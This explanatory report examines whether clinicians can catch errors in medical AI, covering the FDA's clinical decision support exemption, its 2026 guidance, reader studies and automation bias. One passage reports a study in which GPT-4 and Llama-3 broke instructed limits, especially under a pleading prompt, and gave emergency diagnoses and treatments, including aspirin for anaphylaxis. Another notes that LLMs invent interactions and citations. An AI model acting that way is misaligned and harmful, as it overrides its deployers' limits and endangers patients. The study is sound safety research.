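# Clinician review as a safeguard in medical AI regulation, and whether clinicians can perform it

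## Medical AI tools and the clinician's place in them

Medical artificial intelligence (AI) is software that finds patterns in patient data and turns them into output for use in patients' care, such as an outline around a spot on a scan, a percentage, a dose or a paragraph of text. Most of this software learned its patterns from the images or records of earlier patients, and all of it is sometimes wrong. Regulators in the United States, the European Union and Britain tolerate some error, partly because they expect a doctor, nurse or other professional to look at the output before it affects anyone. An arrangement in which a person must see or approve an AI system's output before it takes effect is usually called a human in the loop.

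Clinician review seems a reasonable safeguard, since clinicians routinely check one another's work. It protects the patient only if the clinician can tell a wrong output from a right one, and how hard that is depends a good deal on the information available to her.

### What the clinician receives

Many medical AI products put marks on images. In November 2026 the imaging company Qure.ai announced that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which authorises medical devices for the American market, had cleared its software for finding lung nodules on CT scans (*Qure.ai Adds Two FDA Clearances*, 2026). The software marks nodules between 4 and 30 millimetres across, describes their texture and measures them. If it marks a blood vessel that looks like a nodule, the doctor can look at the spot and dismiss it. But she will find an unmarked nodule only if she searches the whole scan as though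 the software were not there. She also needs to know the product's limits, because a scan without marks may still contain a 3-millimetre nodule, which is outside the range of the clearance.

Other software reads scans as they arrive and moves suspected emergencies, such as bleeding in the brain, to the top of the radiologist's worklist. A false alarm may delay another patient by a few minutes, and it is discovered as soon as somebody opens the scan. If the software misses a bleed, the scan keeps its original place in the list, and the radiologist may not reach it for hours. She cannot notice the mistake before then unless she looks through the whole list at once, which the software is meant to make unnecessary.

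A risk score is even harder to check. DeepHealth's Mammo Risk, which the FDA has also cleared according to RTTNews' *RadNet* (2026), uses an ordinary 3D mammogram to estimate a woman's chance of developing breast cancer within three, four or five years. If a woman with a score of 2% develops cancer the year after, the score was not necessarily wrong, since about two in every hundred women with that score are expected to develop it. A badly calibrated score, one whose percentages do not match how often the disease follows, shows up only across a large group of patients (the study behind the clearance covered more than 65,000 mammograms). The clinician can compare the score with the woman's family history and her answers to a standard questionnaire, but if the two disagree, the clinician still has to work out which to believe.

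When software recommends a treatment, such as a drug or a dose, the typical error is advice that suits most people with the diagnosis but harms the patient being treated. The patient's record may not mention failing kidneys, for example, or a medicine that another doctor prescribed. To notice the error, the clinician needs the missing fact and some idea of why the software made the recommendation. Clinician review is probably most promising for this kind of tool, because the clinician often has information about the patient that the software lacks.

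Harrison.ai has software that drafts the radiologist's report. The company announced in *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026) that the FDA had given the software this status, which speeds up the agency's dealings with a developer but is not an authorisation. If a draft puts a fracture on the wrong side or describes one that does not exist, a radiologist can catch the error by comparing the text with the image. A missing finding is harder to notice because the draft reads just as smoothly without it. The dependable way to notice the gap is to study the images and reach a view before reading the draft, but this uses up much of the time the draft saves.

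The last type of output is an answer from a large language model (LLM), an AI model that generates text and can respond to open-ended clinical questions. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026), a briefing for the US Congress, lists false content among the risks of such models. An LLM could describe a drug interaction or cite an article that does not exist, as confidently as it states everything else. To check the answer, the clinician must already know it or look it up elsewhere. Good past experience with the tool offers only limited reassurance, because the same question can produce a different answer the next day.

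### Measuring the errors

Two figures describe how often a diagnostic tool is right. Sensitivity is the share of people with a disease whom the tool flags. Specificity is the share of people without the disease whom it does not flag. A manufacturer can usually raise one and lower the other by changing how suspicious a finding must look before the tool flags it.

In a hypothetical example, a tool with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 90% reads 1,000 screening scans, 10 of which show a cancer. It marks 9 of the 10 scans with cancer and 99 of the 990 healthy scans. The radiologist checking the results then has 108 marked scans, 9 of which show a cancer, and 892 unmarked scans, one of which shows the cancer the tool missed.

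Of the tool's 100 errors, 99 are false alarms among the marked scans, which the reviewer will check anyway. The remaining error, a missed cancer, is probably the most dangerous. To find it, she has to read 892 unmarked scans with full attention, knowing that the tool is right about 891 of them. With a more sensitive tool, fewer patients would come to harm, but she would get less practice at finding missed cancers. At 99% sensitivity, she would read an average of nearly 9,000 unmarked scans for each one.

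A clinician using an AI tool may rely too heavily on its suggestions, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. It leads to two kinds of error. In an error of commission, the clinician follows incorrect advice. For example, the software marks a harmless cyst as a probable cancer, and a radiologist who would have left it alone orders a biopsy. In an error of omission, the clinician fails to act because the system didn't prompt her. For example, the software leaves a scan unmarked, and the radiologist misses a nodule she would have found on her own.

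Clinicians also miss nodules and order needless biopsies when they work without software, so a wrong decision after wrong advice does not prove that the advice caused the error. To separate automation bias from ordinary error, a researcher has to know what the same clinician, or a comparable one, decides about the same case without the software.

### Deciding, approving and supervising

People use "human in the loop" to describe several different jobs. In one, a clinician makes the decision with AI advice, and nothing happens unless she acts. She examines the patient or reads the scan, reaches a judgement, and treats the software's output as one more piece of information.

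A clinician who approves an AI draft starts with a report or prescription that is already written, and the software's version goes into the record unless she changes it. Her signature looks the same whether she spent ten minutes on the case or five seconds.

A clinician may also supervise many automated actions, for instance by watching a summary screen while software adjusts doses or answers patients' messages. If every action waits for her approval, she is still in the loop, though her workload may be heavy. If the software acts first and she reviews a sample afterwards, the actions outside the sample are those of autonomous AI, meaning a system whose output takes effect without a clinician reviewing the individual case. Suppose that 10 actions in 1,000 are wrong and she inspects 50 at random. Her sample will contain, on average, 0.5 wrong actions. Such sampling can reveal over some months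 that a system is getting worse, but it does very little for a patient who has already received the wrong dose.

The FDA has begun to consider a similar approach. In August 2026 it published a discussion paper on generative AI (AI that produces new text or images, including LLMs). The FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* states that the paper sets no policy. The paper outlines a way to rank what a device does by how independently it acts and how serious the consequences are if someone relies on a wrong output. *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), by Innolitics, a consultancy that prepares companies for FDA review, describes the scale for independence. It runs from plain information, such as a heart disease risk score, to information that pushes someone towards an action, then to action under a clinician's supervision,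 and then to fully autonomous action.

An output can be low on one scale and high on the other. Advice on adjusting a patient's insulin is only information, but it ranks high on the agency's grid because a mistake could do great harm. Among autonomous actions, the agency ranks prescribing antibiotics for a confirmed strep infection below starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke. The agency also intends to judge outputs by what they actually do. According to Innolitics, a line telling the patient to talk to a doctor would not make a directive output less directive.

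The value of clinician review also depends on who does it. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback On Regulatory Approach For Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* reports that the agency is considering whether tools for patients carry more risk than tools for professionals, since patients may be less able to judge an output, and that it raises a similar question about generalists and specialists. The question about generalists is a problem for anyone who relies on clinician review, because a family doctor may want help with a rash for the same reason she would struggle to notice that the help is wrong, which is that she isn't a dermatologist.

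### How many devices the FDA has authorised

The FDA keeps a public list of the AI-enabled devices it has authorised. The software company IntuitionLabs counted 1,614 entries after the update of September 4, 2026. *The Current State Of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (Mesko, 2026) gives the same total, although its yearly figures add up to 1,616. Figures of around 1,450, still in circulation, date from the end of 2025.

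Radiology accounts for 1,230 of the devices, about three quarters, and cardiovascular medicine is second with 154. By Mesko's count, 1,553 devices came through the 510(k) route, in which the manufacturer shows that a product is substantially equivalent to one already legally on the market. Another 40 came through the De Novo route, which is for new kinds of device with low or moderate risk. Only 21 went through premarket approval, the strictest procedure.

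Authorisation is weak evidence of how a device affects patients once clinicians use it. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, searched a trial registry and the medical literature for every device that he counted up to early December 2025. He could link 34 of the 1,357 to a registered prospective trial, and found three that had been evaluated on outcomes such as deaths or hospital readmissions. The search will have missed some studies, such as those that do not name the product, but it would have to have missed a great many to change the overall finding.

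The FDA's list has gaps. According to its *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, the agency finds entries mainly by searching public documents for AI-related terms, and it does not call the list comprehensive. It is unclear whether any listed device uses an LLM. Mesko writes that none does, and the Congressional Research Service, writing in June 2026, was not aware of any authorised device with generative AI. Innolitics, however, points to UpDoc, a product the FDA cleared in December 2025 that has a narrow LLM function supervised by a clinician. The disagreement may be about definitions, since Innolitics also describes UpDoc as a conversation wrapped around a fixed protocol. A general chatbot does not become an authorised device when a doctor uses it on her own phone to ask about a patient.

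For this subject, the most important gap in the FDA's list is the software for clinicians that the law exempts from authorisation. The list therefore doesn't show how much of this software exists.

### What the rules ask of the clinician

Clinical decision support (CDS) is software that gives clinicians information or recommendations about preventing, diagnosing or treating a patient's illness. US law excludes some CDS from the definition of a medical device. One condition, known as Criterion 4, is that the software must be intended to let the clinician independently review the basis of its recommendations. This exemption relies on clinicians more than any of the other rules do, because it treats their review as a reason not to regulate the software. If clinicians cannot do this review, no regulator has reviewed the software in their place.

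The exemption does not cover software that analyses medical images. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) treats such software as a device no matter how well a clinician could check it. The guidance defines health care professionals broadly, including physicians, nurses, pharmacists, dentists, social workers and technologists who have a licence, registration or certificate. These people would bring very different knowledge to the same recommendation.

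For software that does count as a device, the evidence for authorising it can include tests of clinicians using it. Manufacturers of imaging software often run reader studies, which compare clinicians' accuracy on the same cases with and without AI. These studies measure how well a doctor and a program perform together. The result applies to a hospital only if its doctors check the program about as carefully as the doctors in the study, who knew they were taking part in a test.

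Elsewhere, the clinician's check is a legal duty. The European Union's AI Act requires that people be able to oversee high-risk AI systems, and it obliges organisations that use them to assign this task to someone competent. A clinician may also have to answer to a court or professional body for a decision made on a program's advice. If she could not realistically have spotted an error in that advice, the duty to check does not protect the patient and mostly determines who is blamed.

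The rules rely on the clinician at different points, and with different consequences if she fails, but they all assume that she can do roughly the same thing. For her review to work, she needs the facts about the patient, the grounds for the software's output, and enough time to compare the two. She also needs to be able to judge the case without the software, which becomes doubtful if years of relying on it lead to deskilling, the loss of a skill she once had. And when she overrules the software, her corrections must do more good than her mistaken changes to good outputs do harm.

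## The US exemption for software whose basis a clinician can review

The exemption for clinical decision support comes from the 21st Century Cures Act, which became law on December 13, 2016. The act added section 520(o) to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, the statute that gives the FDA authority over medical devices. In FDAnews' *Software Exclusions, Breakthrough Devices Featured in 21st Century Cures Act*, the attorney Jeffrey Shapiro called the new software exclusions "welcome news" for an industry that had struggled to tell whether the FDA regulated its products. He was less sure how the agency would apply the exclusion for decision support, and the FDA has since changed its interpretation of that exclusion more than once.

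### The four criteria

Section 520(o)(1)(E) excludes software from the definition of a device if the software meets four conditions, which the FDA calls Criteria 1 to 4.

Criterion 1 excludes software intended to acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test, or a pattern or signal from equipment that takes measurements from the body. The FDA reads "pattern" as repeated or sequential measurements, so exempt software may use a single blood glucose result but not the readings of a continuous glucose monitor. It may also use a radiologist's written report, as long as it doesn't analyse the scan itself.

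Under Criterion 2, the software must display, analyse or print medical information, either about the patient or from sources such as clinical studies and practice guidelines. Criterion 3 requires it to support or provide recommendations to a health care professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease. Software that gives recommendations to patients or their carers remains a device. The FDA also interprets Criterion 3 as excluding software that replaces or directs the professional's judgement.

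Criterion 4 is the condition that depends on clinician review. It requires that one purpose of the software be "enabling such health care professional to independently review the basis for such recommendations", so that the developer does not intend the clinician to rely primarily on the recommendations.

These criteria don't sort software by how easily a clinician can check it. A risk score based on weight, smoking history and blood pressure can be exempt, while software that marks nodules on a scan cannot, although a clinician can check a marked nodule much more easily than a risk score.

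The word "intended" applies to all four criteria. Software could still meet Criterion 4 even if every doctor in a hospital accepted its recommendations without reading the explanations, because its developer intended the explanations to make review possible. The exemption does not require anyone to check whether clinicians review the recommendations or notice the wrong ones.

Section 520(o)(3) lets the FDA regulate exempt software after finding that its use is reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences. The agency must publish the finding with its evidence, propose an order and allow at least 30 days for comment. Among other things, it must consider whether a professional has a "reasonable opportunity" to review the basis of the recommendation. This factor comes closer to the conditions in a real clinic, though a clinician can have the opportunity and not use it. The FDA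 would also need to learn of the danger first, and device manufacturers' duty to report malfunctions does not cover software that isn't a device.

### What the FDA wants clinicians to see

The FDA explained its current interpretation in guidance issued on January 6, 2026, which it replaced with a corrected version on January 29. The guidance is not binding, and a developer may meet Criterion 4 in another way.

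The agency recommends that the software or its labelling state the product's purpose, its intended users and the patients it is for. The developer should list the medical information the software needs, explain how to obtain it and say how good the data must be. A plain-language description of the algorithm should cover the general method (a panel of experts, for example, or machine learning), the data used to develop it and the results of validation studies. The description is meant to help a clinician judge whether the software is likely to work for her patients. With each recommendation it makes, the software should also show the relevant facts about the patient and anything unknown, such as a missing or corrupted test result.

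The information about the patient is probably the most useful for catching an individual error. Suppose the software recommends a drug that is dangerous for people with failing kidneys, and shows that it found no kidney test in the record. The clinician then knows to check the patient's kidney function. A description of the training data could only help her judge how well the software suits her patients in general.

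The FDA's examples of software that passes include a program that lists treatments for kidney failure based on practice guidelines. It identifies the guidelines, shows how the patient's details match their criteria for each treatment, and points out missing information. The examples of software that fails include a program that suggests follow-up after a mammogram. Its developer trained it on 100,000 cases from 10 clinical sites, but the clinician can't see which facts the program took from the record, which mattered most, or whether the developer tested it on separate data.

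The exemption also doesn't cover a program that ranks treatments for depression using the outcomes reported in a database of clinical studies. The developer doesn't supply the full study reports, and the program doesn't show which studies best match the patient or what warnings are on the drugs' labels. A similar program for chemotherapy drugs provides all of this and is exempt. So the developer of the depression program could take it out of FDA regulation by adding documents and explanations, without changing the ranking or correcting any mistakes in it.

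### Urgent decisions

Software is not exempt if clinicians must act urgently on its recommendations, even if it fully explains them. The FDA reasons that clinicians are unlikely to have time to review the basis of the recommendation. It adds that automation bias gets worse in urgent situations because the user cannot properly consider other information. The agency cites one source for this claim about automation bias, a 2004 conference paper by M. L. Cummings published by an aerospace institute.

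Whether the FDA regulates software can depend on how far ahead it predicts. In one of the FDA's examples, software predicts a patient's risk of future cardiovascular events, such as heart attacks, from weight, smoking history, blood pressure and a blood test for BNP, a hormone that rises when the heart is under strain. The FDA does not intend to regulate this software unless it predicts the risk for the next 24 hours.

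Suppose the software gives a 60-year-old smoker a 20% chance of a heart attack within ten years. His doctor can correct an outdated weight, repeat the blood test, consult a guideline and see him again next month. If the software instead gives him a 20% chance within 24 hours, she has to decide at once whether to send him to hospital. She can see the same inputs and explanation in both cases, but she has little time to use them in the second. An underestimate is worse still, because she may send him home and have no chance to correct the mistake.

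Several of the FDA's other examples also come in pairs, in which one change brings the software back under regulation:

| Software the FDA does not intend to regulate | Change that makes the FDA regulate it |
|---|---|
| Predicts future cardiovascular events | Predicts them for the next 24 hours |
| Chooses a care pathway for chronic low back pain | Does so for acute back pain after an injury |
| Estimates the risk of death 90 days and one year after a lung transplant | Predicts death during surgery or the hospital stay from near real-time measurements |
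| Summarises a radiologist's findings and suggests a diagnosis | Analyses the image to produce the findings |
| Recommends an antibiotic from symptoms and history | Also analyses spectroscopy data to diagnose the infection |

The FDA doesn't specify how soon a decision must be made to count as time-critical. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the 2022 guidance also left this question open. The FDA's examples don't settle it either. The FDA exempts a program that reads a hospital patient's daily blood results and suggests intravenous fluids, although that decision usually can't wait a week. But it regulates software that uses daily readings such as heart rate and blood pressure to predict whether a patient with heart failure will need to be admitted to hospital.

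It makes sense to treat software for urgent decisions differently, since an explanation is useless to a clinician who has no time to read it. But clinicians may also rush decisions that aren't urgent. A family doctor may have a month to decide what to do about a patient's long-term heart risk, and only two minutes of today's appointment to look at the score. If she over-relies on software in ordinary appointments as well as emergencies, excluding urgent uses from the exemption will prevent only some of the harm.

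### Software with a single answer

The largest change from the 2022 guidance concerns software that offers one recommendation instead of several. In 2022 the FDA held that such software failed Criterion 3, because a specific diagnosis or instruction goes beyond supporting the clinician's decision. *New regulatory thinking is needed for AI-based personalised drug and cell therapies* summarised the US position at the time as exempting non-urgent advice that came with alternatives, among other conditions.

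The FDA still says that a specific output fails Criterion 3. But if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other requirements, the agency now intends to exercise enforcement discretion, meaning it will not enforce the rules for devices. Hardian Health's *The FDA’s 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update* describes this as a more relaxed interpretation that permits single recommendations. The software is still legally a device, however, and the FDA could resume enforcement by revising its guidance, without asking Congress.

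Under the old position, a developer whose software had found the one sensible treatment could improve its legal position by adding worse ones to the list. Under the new guidance, a program may suggest a single diagnosis when the alternatives are highly improbable. It may also draft a treatment plan for a patient with cognitive impairment, but a professional should then review, revise and finalise the plan. Innolitics' *2026 Clinical Decision Support and General Wellness Guidance Updates* notes that software can now recommend a treatment plan, which was "a hard no" under the 2022 guidance. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) calls the updates incremental, while McDermott Will & Schulte's *FDA loosens the reins* (2026) describes a move towards a more hands-off approach.

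The FDA does not explain how a developer should establish that only one option is clinically appropriate. Which options are appropriate depends on the patient, and the software may not have all the facts. In the FDA's antibiotic example, the program uses the patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and previous antibiotics, but the FDA does not mention allergies as an input. If the program recommends penicillin for a patient who is allergic to it, the recommendation looks like any other on the screen. The clinician has to remember to ask about allergies, and she no longer has a list of other drugs to prompt her.

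It is uncertain how much protection the list provided, because the FDA accepted ranked lists before the change, as it does now, and a clinician who trusts the software can take the first item. But when the software gives a single recommendation, nearly all the protection has to come from the clinician's review under Criterion 4.

The 2026 guidance did little to relax the treatment of urgent software. According to Covington, the FDA moved the limit on time-critical uses from its discussion of Criterion 3 to that of Criterion 4 without changing its overall approach. The National Law Review noted that the January 6 text still applied the limit to Criterion 3 in at least one place, perhaps through an oversight. The FDA deleted that wording in its January 29 correction, but several examples still describe time-critical software as failing "Criterion 3 or 4".

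### Time, training and testing

The guidance contains five worked examples on Criterion 4, three of software that passes and two of software that fails. In all five, the FDA states that the intended professional "is expected to have sufficient time and training" to understand the guidelines or assess the studies. The outcome in each case depends on the information the developer provides. The examples don't cover software whose explanation is complete but whose users are too busy to read it or can't judge a clinical study.

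The chemotherapy program shows how much the FDA expects of the reader. The program supplies the full reports of the studies behind its ranking, with a short summary of each study's strength. If a recommendation rests on six studies and a doctor needs 15 minutes for each, a proper review takes an hour and a half. She could do this for a difficult case, but hardly for every patient in a clinic. She will more likely read only the summaries and so rely on the developer's account of the evidence.

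The FDA recognizes that too much information can defeat its purpose, and advises developers to present the facts most important to the decision first, with further detail available as needed. It says developers may need to do usability testing "in some cases", but does not specify which cases or what result would be satisfactory. A developer could test whether users find and understand the explanation without testing whether they reject a bad recommendation.

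The validation studies that the FDA wants developers to describe don't fill this gap either. They can show that an algorithm is right 95% of the time, but a study of the algorithm alone can't show how clinicians handle the other 5%, which is what matters for Criterion 4.

A developer could test fairly cheaply whether clinicians catch the software's mistakes by giving them cases that include some wrong recommendations and counting how many they correct. The guidance doesn't prevent such a test, but developers don't have to run one to qualify for the exemption.

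### Whether a large language model can qualify

The 2026 guidance mentions AI and machine learning as methods that developers may need to describe, but has no separate advice for LLMs. Covington lists AI among the subjects the FDA did not address. Orrick's *FDA Eases Oversight for AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support Software and Wearables* (2026) interprets the new enforcement discretion as covering certain generative AI features if clinicians can understand and verify the underlying logic and data inputs. It is doubtful that anyone can understand and verify these for an LLM.

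According to *From “assistant” to “autonomous”*, a paper on legal liability for misdiagnosis, generative LLMs fail the test of independent review. An LLM produces text by calculating probabilities for each next word or part of a word, and a clinician cannot usefully inspect these calculations. If she asks the model for its reasons, she gets more generated text, which may not describe how it reached the first answer. Even when a cited article exists, it may not support the claim, and she has to open it to find out.

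Whether an LLM can meet Criterion 4 depends largely on what "basis" means. An LLM probably cannot meet it if the basis is the process that produced the recommendation, but has a better chance if the basis is the facts and evidence that would justify the recommendation. A doctor can't inspect a colleague's brain, but she can compare the colleague's advice with the guideline and the patient's test results. The FDA's recommendations draw on both meanings. The agency wants clinicians to see the sources and the patient's data, and says it also helps if they understand how the software applied its logic to the patient.

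An LLM would come closest if it were limited to searching a fixed collection of guidelines, quoting the relevant passage and setting the patient's results beside it. The clinician could then check the passage without relying on the model's explanation of its reasoning, but she still would not know whether the model had missed a more relevant passage. In Europe, a product of roughly this kind is a regulated device. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism* reports that Prof Valmed, which uses ChatGPT to search a curated database of guidelines and published literature, received a CE mark (the European sign of conformity) as a moderate-risk device in 2025.

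Developers may be too quick to assume that explaining a tool's output is enough to exempt it. *From Days to Minutes* (2026) describes Sentinel, an LLM agent that sorts remotely monitored patients' readings by urgency, and argues that Sentinel's detailed reasoning, cited data and human oversight align with the FDA's updated guidance. Those features help with review, but a tool that decides which patients need urgent attention may well support time-critical decisions, and a stream of readings may count as a pattern under Criterion 1. If so, a better explanation would not make Sentinel exempt.

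Keeping a general model within the limits of the exemption is also a problem. Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter (2025), in *Unregulated large language models produce medical device-like output*, tested two models from 2024, GPT-4 and Llama-3. They told each model that it was a decision support tool without FDA authorisation, and that it must not replace or direct a professional's judgement, especially in an emergency. They then asked it for advice on preventive care, and after that on an emergency such as a cardiac arrest, a stroke or an opioid overdose. They ran each of five clinical settings five times per model.

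On preventive care, both models' final answers stayed within the limits. In the emergencies, all of GPT-4's answers and 52% of Llama-3's contained a specific diagnosis or treatment of the kind that would make the software a device. The researchers repeated the test with 48 examples from the FDA's own guidance added to the instructions, and the overall rates did not change. They also tested a plea from a desperate intern unsure what to do. In response to the plea, 80% of GPT-4's answers and 36% of Llama-3's broke the limits with the short instructions, compared with 68% of GPT-4's and 76% of Llama-3's when the FDA's examples were added.

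Each of these percentages comes from only 25 answers, and later models may follow such instructions better. The more lasting problem is that users can ask an LLM about anything, whatever purpose its developer labels it for.

Weissman and colleagues judged all the models' suggestions clinically appropriate. This seems inconsistent with their own table of results, in which Llama-3 recommends aspirin for anaphylaxis (a severe allergic reaction) and for an opioid overdose, neither of which aspirin treats. The advice would have broken the limits even if it had been faultless, because "device-like" in this study describes the kind of answer, not its quality.

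The instructions in the study mainly reflected Criterion 3 and the limit on urgent uses. Some answers that offered a single recommendation might now qualify for enforcement discretion if the situation were not urgent, but answers about emergencies still would not. Clinicians were not asked to review the answers, so the study can't show whether they would have recognised the aspirin as a mistake.

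Most general chatbots are not assessed against Criterion 4. Weissman and colleagues explain that the FDA does not regulate them as devices because their developers state that they are not intended for medical advice. A doctor can ask a chatbot with such a disclaimer and a product built for clinicians the same question and get much the same answer, but only the clinical product's developer has to show that the doctor can review the basis for that answer.

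### The case for the exemption

The exemption is easiest to defend for the ordinary software it covers. The FDA's examples include warnings about drug interactions, reminders about vaccinations and alerts for duplicate tests. A program that warns a doctor not to give a certain beta-blocker to a patient with asthma applies a known rule to a fact in the record. The doctor can check both in a minute, and she might otherwise have forgotten the rule. If each such program needed authorisation, developers would probably update them less often and small companies might not build them. Patients would suffer some errors that the software could have prevented.

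A second argument is that clinicians already weigh imperfect advice as part of their job. They use textbooks, journals and colleagues' opinions, none of which need FDA approval. On this view, software that shows its sources is a faster way to use the same material, and the FDA should not interfere with what doctors read.

Scott Gottlieb, a former FDA commissioner, has applied the argument to AI. In AEI's *New FDA policies could limit the full value of AI in medicine*, he recalls an earlier policy that left software unregulated if it explained its recommendations. He criticises the 2022 guidance for tightening the exemption because of concerns about automation bias and urgency. According to RAPS, a publisher of regulatory news, he warned that the FDA could hold back tools that sit alongside a patient's health record and combine several complex streams of data. The Clinical Decision Support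 Coalition, an industry group, petitioned the FDA to withdraw the 2022 guidance.

Critics also argued that the guidance went against the Cures Act. The exemption's wording gives them some support, since it mentions neither automation bias nor urgent decisions. Congress put the clinician's "reasonable opportunity" to review in the separate procedure for returning exempt software to FDA regulation, which requires evidence and public comment. The FDA's best answer is that software cannot enable clinicians to review its basis if they have no time to do so.

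The arguments from access and professional judgement are weaker for the tools Gottlieb has in mind than for a warning about a beta-blocker. That warning applies a known rule to one fact, which a doctor can check. Software that combines hundreds of facts from a record into a new conclusion is useful because it can find what she would have missed, but for the same reason she may not be able to tell when the conclusion is wrong. She can still reject advice that conflicts with something she knows about the patient. But if nothing in the explanation looks wrong to her, she has to trust the software or repeat its work.

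## How device authorisations count on the clinician

If software does not qualify for the exemption, its manufacturer usually needs the FDA's authorisation to sell it. Most makers of AI devices use the 510(k) route, in which they compare the new device with an older product. Both products must have the same intended use, and differences in technology must not raise different questions about safety or effectiveness. If the older product was an aid for radiologists who read every scan themselves, the newer one normally will be too. An assumption about clinicians that the FDA accepted once can therefore carry over to several generations of products, sometimes without anyone testing it again.

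### Instructions and warnings

Every application includes the indications for use, a statement of what the device does, which patients it is for and who is meant to use it. The labelling repeats this statement and adds instructions, warnings and known limitations.

Viz.ai's ContaCT is a good example because many later products followed it. It looks for blockages in the brain's large arteries on the CT scans of people who may be having a stroke, and alerts a specialist by phone. The FDA authorised it through the De Novo route in 2018. According to the indications for use in the FDA's De Novo summary, ContaCT only sends notifications and works alongside the hospital's normal process, and nobody should rely on it "to make or confirm diagnosis". A specialist can preview the scan on her phone, but she is "responsible for viewing non-compressed images on a diagnostic viewer" before making decisions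 about care.

These instructions work well for false alarms, which the specialist discovers when she opens the full scan. But in Viz.ai's test on 300 scans, the software had a sensitivity of about 88%, so it would send no alert for roughly 12 in every 100 patients with a blockage. Those patients depend on the radiologist who routinely reads the scans. ContaCT leaves them no worse off, provided she reads their scans as promptly and carefully as before. If the stroke team starts to treat the lack of an alert as a sign that there is no blockage, these patients are worse off, and a warning about how to handle alerts will not help them.

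The FDA can require a manufacturer to include an instruction in a device's labelling, but it does not supervise how doctors practise. If a specialist ignores the labelling and decides from the compressed preview, the FDA will probably never find out.

### The risk analysis

Manufacturers also have to list the ways a device could hurt someone, estimate how severe and how likely each harm is, and add measures to reduce the risk. Under ISO 14971, the international standard for this work, a manufacturer should first try to make the design safer, then add protective features, and only then turn to information such as warnings and training. An instruction to check the output belongs to that last group.

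Suppose that software misses 5 in every 100 fractures, and the manufacturer assumes that clinicians will find four of the five. The catch rate, which is the share of wrong outputs that the clinician corrects, is then 80%, and one fracture in 100 is still missed. If the true catch rate is 40%, three are still missed, so three times as many patients go home with an untreated fracture as the manufacturer expected, even though the software performs as promised.

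The manufacturer can measure the software's 5% error rate by running it on a large collection of old X-rays. Measuring the catch rate requires testing clinicians, and the result for a specialist in the morning may not hold for a junior doctor at the end of a night shift. The FDA publishes summaries of the devices it clears, but generally not the manufacturers' full risk analyses. A hospital that buys the software therefore usually can't find out what catch rate the manufacturer assumed, or whether it estimated one.

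### How a reader study works

Reader studies come closest to testing the clinician's role. OsteoDetect, which the FDA authorised in 2018, marks fractures of the radius near the wrist on X-rays. In announcing the decision, the FDA said the software was "not intended to replace a clinician's review of the radiograph". OsteoDetect's maker, Imagen, supported the application with a reader study in which 24 clinicians reviewed X-rays from 200 patients.

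Researchers running such a study first collect old cases, with a much higher proportion of disease than a clinic would see. A random set of 200 screening mammograms might contain one or two cancers, too few to measure how well cancers are detected. The researchers then establish the right answer for each case. A biopsy can settle whether a lump was cancer, but for a fracture they often have to rely on the majority view of several experts.

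Next, the researchers recruit readers who resemble the product's intended users. In the fullest design, every reader interprets every case twice, once with the software and once without. A reader might remember a striking X-ray, so the researchers separate her two sessions with a washout period, often about four weeks. Half the readers start with the software and half without it, so that practice doesn't favour one condition. With 24 readers and 200 cases, this design produces 9,600 readings.

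The researchers then compare accuracy, which they can measure by sensitivity and specificity. Some doctors are quicker than others to call a fracture, so researchers often also ask readers to score how strongly they suspect one. They use these scores to calculate the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen case with a fracture gets a higher score than a randomly chosen case without one, counting ties as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1. In the OsteoDetect study, the average AUC rose from 0.84 without the software to 0.89 with it. Sensitivity rose from about 75% to 80%, and specificity from 89% to 91%. The analysis also has to allow for chance in the choice of both readers and cases, because another 24 clinicians would have done somewhat better or worse.

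This is decent evidence, and better than a test of the software alone. The same clinicians did better with the software than without it, and if they had followed its wrong marks often enough, their average would have dropped. The weakness is in the average. In a hypothetical study of 200 cases, a typical reader might do as follows:

| | Cases | Reader right without software | Reader right with software |
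|---|---|---|---|
| Software right | 180 | 144 (80%) | 162 (90%) |
| Software wrong | 20 | 16 (80%) | 8 (40%) |
| All cases | 200 | 160 (80%) | 170 (85%) |

The manufacturer can truthfully report that accuracy rose by five percentage points, even though the clinician's accuracy halved on the cases where she needed to overrule the software. The result also depends on how often the software errs. If it were wrong in 30% of cases at a hospital because it works poorly with the scanners there, the same clinician would be right 75% of the time with the software and 80% without it. In this example, the software lowers her accuracy wherever its error rate is above 20%.

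Manufacturers generally have the data to fill in such a table, since they know what the software marked and what each reader decided. Twenty cases would give only a rough estimate, and a more precise one would require a study that includes more of the software's mistakes.

Rare diseases cause a similar problem. If 10 of the 200 cases show an unusual type of fracture and the software finds all of them, it could still miss about a quarter of such fractures in practice, because software that finds 74% of them has a 5% chance of finding ten in a row. Readers in these studies also see disease often enough to expect it, whereas a radiologist who has just read 150 normal mammograms may search the next one less carefully.

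The readers usually work without patients waiting or phone calls interrupting them. They use the software for a few hundred cases, and normally nobody tells them which of its marks were wrong. After six months in a hospital, a doctor may have seen thousands of correct marks and stopped looking closely at unmarked areas, or seen so many false alarms that she ignores the marks. A two-session study can't show which of these will happen.

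Makers of triage software generally don't need a reader study. Viz.ai, for example, tested how accurately its ContaCT software found blockages and how much sooner it could notify a specialist. That is reasonable if doctors keep reading every scan as they did before, but testing the software alone doesn't show whether they do.

### Software that drafts the report

Generative tools rely more on the clinician's review. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input On How To Regulate Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* describes two that received Breakthrough Device designation in 2026, which Harrison.ai also announced for its drafting software. In March the FDA gave it to Cognita Chest X-Ray, a model that drafts preliminary findings from images for a physician to review. In June the imaging company Aidoc announced the designation for First Read, which drafts preliminary report text from chest X-rays for a radiologist.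 The FDA grants the designation to devices that could improve the diagnosis or treatment of serious conditions. It is not an authorisation, and it is not evidence that the drafts are accurate.

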